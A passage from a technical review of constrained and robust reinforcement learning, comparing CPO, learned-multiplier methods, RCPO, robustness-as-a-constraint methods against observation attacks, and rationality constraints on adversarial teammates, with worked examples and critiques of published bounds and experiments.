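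The docking robot shows both effects. With δ = 0.01, its probability of trying to dock cannot drop from 0.8 to 0.404 in one update. It falls instead to 0.74, 0.68, 0.61, 0.54, 0.46 and finally 0.421. Only the last step reaches the constraint, and the robot ends 0.00005 below the floor, compared with 0.004 for the single jump. For that last step, the formula allows a shortfall of 0.0014, about 30 times the actual one.

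### CPO against a learned multiplier

The original experiments had two tasks. In one, a simulated robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe area. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. The main baseline was a primal-dual method that took the same trust-region steps as CPO and carried its multiplier over between rounds.

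CPO brought the cost almost exactly to its limit in the simpler tasks and close to it in the others. The primal-dual method usually satisfied the constraint by the end of training, but not throughout. When the ant learned to run, around round 350, its cost jumped before the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

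Fixed penalties did worse. On the ant's circle task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very large costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn reward. CPO finds a suitable weight without this tuning. But Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for the competing multiplier, so a better-tuned version might have come closer to CPO.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Achiam also co-wrote, with Ray and Amodei, reversed this result. It introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, fragile objects and moving obstacles, whose layout changes in every episode. The table gives average results at the end of training on 18 tasks, with three runs per task, relative to PPO without a constraint. "Excess cost" is the cost above the limit, and "cost during training" is the average cost per step over the whole run.

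| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a learned multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a learned multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either multiplier method, but it removed only about 40% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks its constraint below every agent that satisfies it, so CPO does worse by their criterion. When OpenAI announced *Safety Gym*, it called the multiplier methods "surprisingly better than CPO".

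CPO's lack of memory may be part of the reason. Suppose every update lowers the cost by slightly less than the surrogate predicts. Each round, CPO measures the remaining violation, computes a step that should remove it, and falls short in the same way. A learned multiplier grows as long as the violation lasts, so it eventually makes up for the error. This accumulation also causes the oscillations that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel later tried to reduce. However, the Safety Gym results don't isolate this effect, and the harder tasks may also have made CPO's estimates worse.

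Later comparisons are mixed:

- *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of practical planning problems, found that CPO and TRPO with a learned multiplier were among the most stable methods, and that the latter had the best overall trade-off between reward and violations.
- *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that multiplier methods oscillated around the limit, and it treats CPO and related trust-region methods as strong baselines.
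- *SB-TRPO* (2025) found that PPO with a learned multiplier often ended with poor reward, poor safety or both. CPO and TRPO with a multiplier were safer on some of the harder tasks, but often with negative rewards.
- In *SteinGate* (2026), both PPO and TRPO with learned multipliers stayed above the cost limit for long periods.

Each of these papers except *SafeOR-Gym* proposes its own method, so its authors had less reason to tune the baselines carefully. TRPO with a learned multiplier, which combines a trust region for the policy with a memory of past violations, probably performs most consistently. Its long violations in *SteinGate* show that even this combination is unreliable.

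*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) changes the shape of the trust region by redefining the distance between policies so that, in the ideal version, every trust region contains only safe policies. Its practical algorithm, C-TRPO, must still estimate the cost from samples, but it needs no more computation than CPO and had smaller violations than common alternatives at similar returns. For physical systems, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate safeguards during both training and use, because a learned multiplier can allow violations while it adapts.

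### When the worst environment depends on the new policy

CPO's surrogate assumes that the old and new policies act in the same environment, but in a robust constrained problem each policy has its own worst environment. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) extends the local approach to this case for rectangular sets. Its algorithm, Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), requires a worst-case return to be at least a given threshold.

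Let P be the worst environment for the current policy π, and P′ the worst for a new policy π′. The current policy earns at least as much in P′ as in P, because P is its own worst case. Therefore

worst-case return of π′ − worst-case return of π ≥ J(π′, P′) − J(π, P′).

Both terms on the right use the same environment, so the ordinary identity and its error bound apply there. But an algorithm would need data from P′, the worst environment for a policy it has not yet chosen. Finding P′ would require a separate search over adversaries for every candidate policy.

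Sun and colleagues use P instead. They argue that the worst-case return changes only gradually with the policy, so the current policy's worst environment should still be informative for nearby policies. They also prove that the substitute matches the true worst-case return in both value and slope at the current policy, which is another instance of the envelope theorem.

P′ is the worst environment for the new policy π′, so the return of π′ in the old environment P is at least as high as in P′. Using P instead of P′ can therefore make the constraint look easier to satisfy than it is, but never harder.

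This does no harm in the docking problem, because the worst environment for charging is the same for every policy, and the worst environment for work is too. Starting from a docking probability of 0.8, an exact version of RCPO with δ = 0.01 gets very close to the best feasible policy in six updates. No multiplier on the full Lagrangian selects that policy, but RCPO can find it because each update enforces the constraint directly instead of trading it against the objective over the whole range of policies.

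Ties between environments are more dangerous. Suppose an adversary sends a robot to hall A or hall B, where it chooses once between charging and working. It must charge at least half the time in each hall, and it currently charges exactly half the time in both. The halls tie, so the search may return A as the worst case for charging and B as the worst case for work. With δ = 0.01, the update then cuts charging in B to 43%, but the surrogate constraint still holds because it covers only A.

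In the next round, B is the worst hall for charging and A is the worst for work, so the update restores charging in B and cuts it in A. The worst-case charging rate can stay at 43% however long training continues. The violation here shrinks with the square root of δ, rather than in proportion to δ as in the docking problem. The proof that the slopes match does not cover this case, because the worst-case return has no single slope at a tie.

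### The steps of RCPO

Each round requires two searches over adversaries, however many candidate policies the update considers.

1. Search for the environment that is worst for the current policy's return, using gradient steps on the transition probabilities and moving the result back into the uncertainty set after each one.
2. Run the current policy there, and find the policy in the trust region with the highest surrogate return.
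3. Search for the environment that is worst for the current policy's constraint, and run the policy there too.
4. Move the policy from step 2 to the nearest one, in KL divergence, that satisfies the surrogate constraint.

The separate fourth step replaces CPO's recovery step. If the current policy badly breaks its constraint, CPO's small problem can have no solution. In that case, RCPO can leave the trust region to reach the surrogate's feasible set.

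When there are few states, the robust Bellman recursion could also find the two worst environments. For larger problems, Sun and colleagues describe the environment with adjustable parameters. One version scales the probability of each next state by an exponential factor that depends on the state's features. Another builds the transition probabilities from a mixture of Gaussians.

The published formulas for the fourth step contain two errors. The surrogate constraint omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) that appears earlier in the paper, which understates the effect of a policy change by a factor of 200 at γ = 0.995. The simplified version for neural networks also uses the sign for an upper limit, although the constraint sets a lower limit on return. As written, it would reduce the constraint return when it was already too low. The reported results suggest that the code did not follow the printed formula,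 but they are not conclusive.

### What the robust guarantee allows

If the current policy is feasible, the paper proves that one update can break the constraint by at most

κ + M/(1 − γ) × (3L + 2γε/(1 − γ)) × √(δ/2).

Here κ is the largest error in the search for the worst environment. M compares how often the current policy visits each state in different environments, and is at least 1. L is the square root of the number of actions divided by (1 − γ)², and ε has the same role as in CPO's bound.

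With two actions, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and the most favourable value of M, the term containing L is 300,000. If ε = 1, the term containing ε adds 1,400, which is CPO's entire bound. Both terms exceed 100, the highest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The theorem also limits how much the worst-case return can fall, by a similar amount with 2L in place of 3L. This does not guarantee that the return improves, although Sun and colleagues describe it as a guarantee of reward improvement. The proof uses the closeness of the two policies but not the fact that the algorithm chose the new one to raise the return, so it would apply equally to a policy picked at random from the trust region.

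If the current policy is infeasible, both bounds loosen as its violation grows. M is always finite if the agent has some chance of starting in every state. In the example with two halls, M is infinite because the robot never visits hall B when the adversary sends it to hall A. Giving the robot a 10% chance of starting in each hall would make M finite, but the first update would still leave a violation of about 0.06.

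### Experiments with RCPO

Sun and colleagues first compared RCPO with four other methods on three small problems with KL uncertainty sets, running each method five times. PCPO and CUP handle constraints but train without an adversary. R3C estimates worst-case values but improves the policy with an ordinary update. Robust value iteration maximises the worst-case return and ignores the constraint.

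| Problem | Floor | Set radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler betting on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time | 2.5 | 0.1 | Only RCPO met the floor throughout training |
| Chain of 40 positions, with a 10% chance of slipping | 6 | 0.15 | All five methods met the floor, but PCPO and CUP earned less than robust value iteration |
| Crossing a 4 × 4 frozen lake with holes | 0.7 | 0.1 | Only RCPO met the floor, and it earned more than PCPO and CUP |

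On the gambler problem, RCPO also got nearly as much reward as robust value iteration, so the constraint reduced its reward only slightly. R3C's failures on two problems are the best evidence for RCPO's update, because R3C also plans for the worst case. The PCPO and CUP results mainly show what happens without an adversary.

The fourth test used neural networks on a version of the apple-gathering task from the CPO paper, with γ = 0.995, a limit of 0.1 and 50,000 steps of data per update. Gaussian noise disturbed the environment during testing. RCPO satisfied the constraint and earned much more than CPO, PCPO and CUP. CUP broke the constraint so badly that the paper leaves it out of that comparison. Random noise is much milder than an adversary, so this test does not measure the worst-case return RCPO is meant to protect.

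Sun and colleagues criticise the robust primal-dual method of Wang and colleagues for allowing constraint violations during training, but none of the experiments includes that method. The experiments therefore do not show whether local updates are better than a learned multiplier when both methods plan for an adversary.

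## Making robustness to corrupted observations a constraint

A faulty sensor or a deliberate attack can corrupt what an agent observes without changing the environment. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) require a policy's return under such an attack to stay above a minimum, and enforce this constraint with a learned multiplier. Measuring that return during training is far too slow, so they replace it with a bound computed from ordinary training data. The bound is so loose that their working algorithms have to weaken it, and most of the resulting policies lose more return under attack than the constraint was meant to allow.

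### An adversary inside a small box

At each step the adversary sees the true state s and shows the agent a false one, s̃. The agent picks its action from π(· | s̃), but the environment responds according to s. The adversary may shift each number in the observation by at most ε, so the false states it can show form a small box around the true one.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sets out this model and tests it on simulated robots. The limit ε applies to rescaled observations, so the value of 0.075 used for Hopper, a one-legged robot, lets the adversary move each sensor reading by about 7.5% of its standard deviation. A Hopper policy trained with ordinary PPO earned 3,168 without an attack and 734 under the strongest one. Random shifts within the same limit lowered its return only to 2,915, so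 most of the damage comes from how the adversary chooses the shifts. Training on attacked runs did not help. With attacks on half the training steps, the policy earned only 174 even when tested without an attack.

For a fixed policy, the adversary again faces a Markov decision process of its own, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a Bellman recursion gives the exact worst-case return:

V(s) = min over s̃ in the box around s of Σₐ π(a | s̃) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

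Finding a good policy is harder because the adversary can make one state look like another. In a three-state example, the policy that is best without an adversary gets no reward when the adversary swaps the observations, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still gets some reward. With an adversary, sometimes no policy is best from every starting state.

The recursion is impractical for a robot with continuous sensor readings, so testers train an attacker and see how much damage it does.

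### What a direct check costs

Andam and colleagues use three kinds of attacker:

- Robust SARSA (RS) learns the value of each action to the agent, then shifts the observation to draw out a low-value action.
- SA-RL, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains a second policy that outputs the shift and earns the negative of the agent's reward.
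- PA-AD trains a policy that names a harmful action, then looks for a shift that pushes the agent towards it.

An attacker's success depends heavily on its training settings, and the best settings differ from one policy to the next. The companion paper *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports attacks on six defences using the same 432 PA-AD settings. The strongest 5% of settings against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. A tester who reuses settings that worked against another policy can therefore run a weak attack and wrongly conclude that the policy is robust.

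They address this by trying 776 settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 2,328 attackers per method and task. One such evaluation takes about 1,382 CPU-hours: 935 for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for RS. Training a policy with one of their constrained methods takes 2.5 to 3.2 hours of wall-clock time.

A primal-dual loop would need this check after every update. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) make 976 updates in 2 million training steps, the same number of steps that Andam and colleagues use. At 1,382 CPU-hours per check, 976 checks would take about 1.35 million CPU-hours, or 154 years on a single core. The measured return could still be higher than the true worst-case return, because a stronger attacker might exist.

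### Three penalties that need no attacker

Three earlier methods avoid training an attacker by adding a penalty to the training loss. All of them rely on convex relaxation, which passes the whole box of observations through the policy network and returns a lower and an upper limit for each output. No shift inside the box can push an output past these limits, but they may be wider than necessary.

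**SA-Reg**, from Zhang and colleagues, penalises the largest change in action probabilities that the adversary can cause at each visited state. Robot policies usually draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean the network outputs. For these policies, the penalty is half the squared shift in the mean, divided by the variance. SA-Reg ignores the consequences of the change, so it penalises a swerve in open space as much as the same swerve beside a drop.

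**Radial**, introduced by Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), does take into account which actions matter. It computes the ordinary training loss after giving each better-than-average action the lowest probability that the limits allow, and each worse-than-average action the highest. The averages come from runs without an attack, so Radial leaves out the effects of further attacks later in the run.

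**WocaR-RL**, from Liang and colleagues, considers a longer horizon by training an extra network to estimate the return after an action if the attack continues for the rest of the run. The training target is the immediate reward plus γ times the lowest value among the actions the adversary could induce next. Ordinary runs provide enough data because the attack changes which action the agent takes but not what the action does. The policy then learns to favour actions with high worst-case values.

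The published version of WocaR-RL also includes an SA-Reg penalty that gives more weight to states where a bad action would do more harm. Andam and colleagues leave this penalty out of the baseline they label WocaR-RL. They separately test that baseline with an ordinary SA-Reg penalty added.

### A fixed weight is a fixed multiplier

Each of these methods minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty, with λ fixed throughout training. Designers find λ by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues tried six values between 0.003 and 1 for PPO.

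Andam and colleagues point out that this amounts to a Lagrangian with a multiplier that never changes. If the constraint is C(π) ≤ Δ, the Lagrangian is

J(π) − λ (C(π) − Δ).

While λ is fixed, λΔ is a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, so the algorithm maximises J(π) − λC(π).

A designer who fixes λ is therefore solving a constrained problem, but learns its tolerance only after finding the policy. Suppose the policy that maximises J − λC has a penalty of 0.3. Then no policy with a penalty of 0.3 or less earns a higher return, so this policy is also the best one for a tolerance of 0.3. With a learned multiplier, the designer chooses the tolerance and the algorithm finds λ. But for some tolerances, as in the docking problem, no value of λ selects the right policy.

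*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) had already combined the two approaches. A baseline in the paper uses a Lagrangian loss for safety costs and adds an SA-Reg penalty with a separate weight.

### Two choices of floor

Let πʷᶜ stand for the way policy π behaves under the strongest attack. In each round, Andam and colleagues start from the current policy πₖ and aim to solve

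maximise J(π) subject to J(πʷᶜ) ≥ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ,

where the second constraint is a trust region. They call the approach Robustness as a Constraint, or RaC, and consider two values for the floor d.

RaC-Mono sets d to the current policy's worst-case return to keep robustness from getting worse. This never forces a fragile policy to become robust. Also, if the new policy's worst-case return falls below d, the next round uses that lower return as d, so small losses can accumulate. Losing 0.1% in each of 976 rounds would remove 62% of the original worst-case return.

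RaC-SA and RaC-Radial instead limit how much an attack can reduce the return. They set d = J(π) − Δ, where Δ is a fraction η of the size of the current return. With η = 0.2 and a current return of 100, an attack may reduce the return by at most 20.

### The surrogates

The bounds come from the CPO paper by Achiam and colleagues, which compares the returns of any two policies. Here the two policies are π and the same policy under attack. Let R be the largest reward in absolute value. Then

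J(π) − J(πʷᶜ) ≤ α × (average difference between π and πʷᶜ), where α = 2R/(1 − γ)².

The difference is the same measure as in the CPO bound, averaged over the states that π visits. Zhang and colleagues had published a similar bound that uses the largest difference over all states. Their constant is 19,802 instead of 20,000 at γ = 0.99 and R = 1 because they left out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term.

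The training data comes from πₖ, not from the new policy π, so the usable bounds need an extra term for the change between the two. Write A for the average difference that the attack makes to π, and B for the average difference between π and πₖ, both over the states that πₖ visits. The three surrogate constraints are

- RaC-SA: αA + 2αB ≤ Δ
- RaC-Radial: M + α₁A + (α₁ + α)B ≤ Δ
- RaC-Mono: W − α₂A − γα₂B ≥ 0

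In RaC-Radial, M is −1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the actions that π takes under attack. In RaC-Mono, W is 1/(1 − γ) times the average worst-case advantage of the actions that π takes when it is not under attack. The constants α₁ and α₂ resemble α, but they depend on the largest advantage instead of the largest reward, and α₁ also has an extra factor of γ.

The Radial bound gives a reason to combine Radial with SA-Reg, a combination that other researchers had already found to work. M measures the harm an attack does in states the agent visits now, and α₁A accounts for the attack leading the agent into other states.

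Andam and colleagues claim a similar result for WocaR-RL, but that bound has no new content. By the performance-difference identity, the average worst-case advantage over π's own states, divided by 1 − γ, is exactly the loss G that the attack causes. If A is also averaged over those states, their bound reads

G ≤ −G + 2αA,

which rearranges to G ≤ αA, the SA-Reg bound. The WocaR-RL term lowers the right-hand side only when the loss is larger, so the theorem gives no reason to add it. RaC-Mono has a better foundation because its surrogate bounds the change in worst-case return from one policy to the next.

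The multiplier is updated in the usual way after each batch of runs. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial measure the violation as C − Δ, and RaC-Mono measures it as −C, where C is the left-hand side of the surrogate constraint.

CPO's surrogate is exact at the current policy, so its error vanishes as the steps get smaller. The RaC surrogates are inexact even at the current policy, so smaller steps do not eliminate their error. For example, if RaC-Mono leaves the policy unchanged, the worst-case return stays the same and the true constraint holds, but the surrogate constraint is usually violated.

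### How loose the bound is

If γ = 0.99 and rewards are between −1 and 1, then α = 20,000. With a tolerated loss of 20, RaC-SA requires A to be at most 0.001, even if the policy doesn't change between rounds. This means that, on average, the attack may shift at most a thousandth of the probability from some actions to others.

Some problems need a limit this strict. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 per step until it takes a fatal action, and -1 per step from then on. An attack that raises the chance of the fatal action from 0 to 0.001 at each step lowers the expected return by 18.2, close to the bound of 20. But if a wrong action only affects the reward for its own step, the same attack lowers the return by at most 0.2. The bound has to cover both cases, so it is a hundred times too large for the second.

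Ordinary policies can far exceed the limit. If an attack moves the mean of a normal distribution by a tenth of its standard deviation, the difference between the original and shifted distributions is 0.04, or forty times the limit. Andam and colleagues estimate this difference from the KL divergence, which gives a higher value of 0.05. The surrogate then predicts a loss of 1,000, although no policy in this example can lose more than 200.

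### What the working algorithms change

The algorithms that Andam and colleagues actually run differ from the theory in three ways.

Andam and colleagues drop the terms in B because PPO's clipping is supposed to keep successive policies close, and keeping the terms as well would make the updates too cautious. They prove that RaC-SA can then exceed its tolerated loss by up to 2αB. If the average KL divergence between successive policies is 0.01, as in the CPO experiments, B can be as high as 0.071 and the excess as high as 2,828. Clipping does not strictly keep the policies even that close, because it only removes the incentive for large changes.

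**They estimate the constants from the current batch.** They use the largest reward or advantage seen in recent runs instead of the largest possible one. The estimate therefore leaves out any disaster the agent has not yet encountered, even though an attack may lead the agent straight to it.

**They rescale the constraint's gradient.** The policy moves in the direction

∇J − λβ∇C, where β = |∇J| / |∇C|.

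This gives the two gradients equal length before λ is applied, a technique they take from Stooke and colleagues. A constant of 20,000 can then no longer overwhelm the return. In RaC-SA the constant has no effect on the policy step, since multiplying C by it doesn't change the gradient's direction.

The constant still affects the multiplier, whose update uses the unscaled value of C. In the example with a predicted loss of 1,000 and a tolerance of 20, the smallest step size that Andam and colleagues tried, 0.00001, raises λ by 0.0098 per round. The largest, 0.005, raises it by 4.9. They also cap λ at 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05, chosen by trial and error. At the smallest step size, λ would reach a cap of 0.05 in six rounds and a cap of 1 in 103. Unless the policy quickly became much less sensitive, λ would then stay at its cap, which would again make it a fixed weight that the designer tunes by hand.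 The published training curves show returns but not multipliers, so it is unclear how often this happened.

Rescaling also changes what the multiplier does. In an ordinary Lagrangian method, the policy settles where the weighted gradient of the constraint cancels the gradient of the return. Here the constraint's weighted gradient is always λ times as large as the return's, so the two cannot cancel when λ is below 1. With exact gradients, every small enough step would raise the nominal return, however badly the policy violated the constraint, until the return's gradient reached zero. The constraint can therefore steer training towards a robust policy, but it cannot keep the policy at the edge of the feasible set.

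Very little of the guarantee still holds after these changes. Convex relaxation still certifies how far an attack can move the mean action at any given observation. But the bound on violations applies only if the policy satisfies the surrogate with the true constants, and training doesn't ensure that the policy satisfies the surrogate or that the constants it uses are the true ones.

### Results on three simulated robots

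Andam and colleagues tested eight methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, with ε at 0.15, 0.075 and 0.05 respectively. Each cell in the table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any of the three kinds of attacker.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
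| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |

Adding SA-Reg improved both Radial and WocaR-RL on every task, sometimes enormously. This is the clearest result in the table.

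A RaC method also had the highest worst-case return on each task, but it was RaC-SA on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial on Hopper and Walker2d. They beat the best fixed-weight method by 188 on HalfCheetah, 336 on Hopper and 200 on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues emphasise much larger gains, such as 3,465 for RaC-SA on Walker2d, but these are relative to using one penalty alone.

Each RaC method also did worse than another method in at least one environment. On Walker2d, RaC-Mono's worst-case return was 1,603, against 4,444 for WocaR-RL with SA-Reg. RaC-Radial did worse than plain Radial on HalfCheetah, and RaC-SA did slightly worse than SA-Reg on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial earned 4,681 against the RS attacker but only 3,728 against SA-RL, which shows why testers need several kinds of attacker.

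Returns vary widely between episodes. RaC-Radial earned an average of 4,849 against RS on Walker2d, with a standard deviation of 2,002. The reported averages are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes, so the published figures can't rule out frequent falls. An agent that earned 4,850 in four-fifths of its episodes and nothing in the rest would have an interquartile mean of 4,850 and a standard deviation of 1,940. The constraint applies to the ordinary mean, which would be only 3,880.

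All the scores are probably too favorable, because Andam and colleagues used the same attackers to select each method's best agent and to score it. From each method's training runs, they kept agents that did well without an attack and dropped those that did badly against 40 RS attackers. They then ran all the attackers on the remaining agents and reported the agent with the best result. The searches for RaC-SA and RaC-Radial also covered more settings, with up to 48 combinations of multiplier step size, cap and tolerance, compared with four penalty weights for SA-Reg or Radial.

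Other differences make it hard to attribute the gains to the learned multiplier. The fixed-weight methods trained with a box that grew from zero to full size over the first three-quarters of training, while the RaC methods used the full box from the start. Only the RaC methods used gradient rescaling. No experiment isolated the multiplier's effect by fixing it while keeping the full box and gradient rescaling.

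At least one baseline may also be weak. The SA-Reg agent here had a return of 803 against RS on Walker2d, while Zhang and colleagues reported 2,168 and 2,606 for two versions of SA-Reg. The figures are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used an older version of the simulator and far fewer attackers.

Advis, the companion paper's own method, had a higher worst-case return than any RaC method on Hopper (1,569), but a lower one than the best RaC method on HalfCheetah (4,111) and Walker2d (2,155). Advis estimates the worst-case return directly, without a constant like α, by reweighting ordinary runs according to how likely their actions would be under attack. The weights are products of many ratios and can be very noisy, so Andam and colleagues compute them over short stretches of each run. Such an estimate might make a better constraint than the loose bound, but neither paper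 tests this.

### The tolerance does not control the loss

A designer would expect setting η to 10% to produce a more robust policy than setting it to 50%, perhaps with a lower return when nobody attacks. Andam and colleagues tried three tolerances and measured returns only against RS attackers. The last two columns give the tolerance of the agent in the main results and the share of its return that the strongest attack removed.

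| Task and method | η = 10% | η = 20% | η = 50% | Tolerance in main results | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 | 50% | 4% |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 | 20% | 37% |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 | 20% | 53% |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 | 20% | 43% |
| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 | 10% | 33% |
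| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 | 10% | 17% |

A tolerance of 20% gave the most consistent results. Tightening it to 10% made RaC-Radial fail almost completely on HalfCheetah, while loosening it to 50% gave RaC-SA its best result there. On Walker2d, tighter tolerances gave more robust policies, as expected.

Five of the six agents in the main results lost more than their tolerance. The exception, RaC-SA on HalfCheetah, had the loosest tolerance and lost far less than it allowed. The comparison is approximate, because η applies to the discounted return of the randomised policy used in training, whereas the tests measure the undiscounted return of a deterministic version. But these differences are unlikely to explain a loss of 53% against a tolerance of 20%. For now η is one more setting to tune, and a designer who needs a particular level of robustness still has to spend computation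 on the attackers.

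## Requiring an adversarial partner to be rational

The adversaries in the earlier cases have a budget, such as a limit on how far they can shift an observation. A budget is harder to set when the adversary is a teammate, because a teammate can ruin a shared task with ordinary actions. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) instead requires the teammate to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one partner it might have. Checking this exactly would require searching over possible partners and solving a separate reinforcement-learning problem for each. The paper's algorithm avoids this check by training the adversary towards a best response and steering the training by choosing the partner.

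### Sabotage as the easiest attack

In a cooperative game all players receive the same reward, so an adversary that hurts its teammate also hurts itself. Lauffer and colleagues use "self-sabotage" to mean behaviour against an agent's own interests in the underlying game. One of their test environments is the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make soup in a small kitchen. Their videos show an unconstrained adversary blocking the plate dispenser so that nobody can serve a dish. The victim learns nothing from this attack, because no policy does well against it.

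A smaller game from the paper has the same problem. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Column C | Column D | Column E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Row B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

D is worse than C for the column player whichever row the partner picks. An adversary still chooses D if the partner plays B, because it lowers the payoff to −1.

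Sabotage is also a problem for adversarial diversity, a method for producing varied training partners. It trains several pairs of players to score well within each pair (self-play) and badly when players from different pairs meet (cross-play). In this game, the pairs (A, C) and (B, E) each score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. Replacing C with D lowers the first pair's self-play score from 1 to 0.9 and one of the two cross-play scores from 0 to −1. With the weight of 0.25 that Lauffer and colleagues put on cross-play, the total score rises from 2 to 2.15. The method therefore rewards sabotage, although the players have not found a new way to cooperate.

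### The constraint as regret

Let U(π, ν) be the return of the adversary's policy π with partner ν. The rationality constraint requires that, for some ν, no other policy earns more than π. Lauffer and colleagues leave the constraint in that form. Their paper does not include the regret version or the Lagrangian below, which make the constraint comparable with the earlier ones.

With a given partner, a policy's regret is the best achievable return minus its own. Taking the partner for which this is smallest gives

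g(π) = min over ν of [ max over π′ of U(π′, ν) − U(π, ν) ].

A policy satisfies g(π) ≤ 0 exactly when it is a best response to some partner. In the table, C is a best response to a partner who plays A, and E is a best response to one who plays B, so both have g = 0. D comes closest to being a best response when its partner always plays A. It then earns 0.9 instead of 1, so its g is 0.1.

For a game with one move, a small linear program computes g. In Overcooked, each candidate partner defines a new reinforcement-learning problem, which an algorithm must solve to compute the regret with that partner. The algorithm must repeat this for other partners to find the minimum.

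Stopping the two searches early causes opposite errors. If the algorithm misses the right partner, g is too high and a rational policy looks irrational. If it misses the best response to a partner, g is too low. For example, an algorithm that considered a partner playing A but never found C would treat D as the best response and accept the sabotage as rational.

### A multiplier that may have no limit

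Suppose the victim's policy is fixed. The adversary's Lagrangian is

−(victim's return with π) − λ g(π).

If the victim plays B, then C scores 0 and D scores 1 − 0.1λ, so λ must exceed 10 to deter sabotage. The less regret D has, the larger λ must be. For example, if D earned 0.99 with a partner playing A, its regret would be only 0.01 and λ would have to exceed 100.

Regret is never negative, so no policy satisfies the constraint with any slack, and Slater's condition fails. The bound on the multiplier from Ding and colleagues divides by that slack, which is zero here. The same difficulty arises in bilevel problems, in which one optimisation problem appears inside the constraints of another. Bai, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Limiting Stationarity of Regularized Gap-Function Reformulations for Bilevel Optimization with Unbounded Multipliers*, explain that such constraints generally fail the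 standard conditions that keep multipliers bounded. Their convergence result allows unbounded multipliers, but it assumes that the inner problem is convex, which is not true of a policy's return.

For a related type of bilevel problem, *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) finds that when such a condition fails, the set of valid multipliers at a solution is either unbounded or empty. The set is unbounded in the table game, since every λ from 10 upwards gives the right bound. An empty set is worse because no finite λ enforces the constraint.

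Suppose two robots carry a tray, and their loss is the squared difference between the heights at which they hold it. The victim can reach heights from 0 to 1, and the adversary from 0 to 2. Each robot's best response is to match its partner's height, so a rational adversary stays between 0 and 1. If the victim holds its end at 0, the adversary's most damaging rational choice is 1. For a height a above 1, the adversary's Lagrangian is a² − λ(a − 1)², which is highest at a = λ/(λ − 1). The adversary therefore chooses 1.1 when λ is 11 and 1.01 when λ is 101, and it breaks the constraint at every finite λ.

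Tolerating a small regret would restore Slater's condition, but it would also allow some sabotage. In the table game, a tolerance of 0.1 lets the adversary play D every time. A tolerance of 0.05 lets it play D half the time, which lowers the victim's payoff to −0.5.

*Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026) credits Ye and Zhu with identifying calmness as the condition to use for such problems. Roughly, a problem is calm if relaxing the constraint by ε improves the objective by at most a fixed multiple of ε. The table game is calm, with a multiple of 10. The tray problem is not calm, because the ratio of the adversary's gain to the tolerance keeps growing as the tolerance shrinks. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the adversary already gains 0.02, which is 200 times the tolerance.

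Averaging policies, which closed the gap for the docking robot, doesn't reliably help here, because a mixture of two rational policies can be irrational. Suppose one action earns 1 with partner A and 0 with partner B, a second earns the reverse, and a third earns 0.6 with either. The first action is the best response to A, and the second is the best response to B. A coin toss between them earns 0.5 with every partner, less than the 0.6 from the third action.

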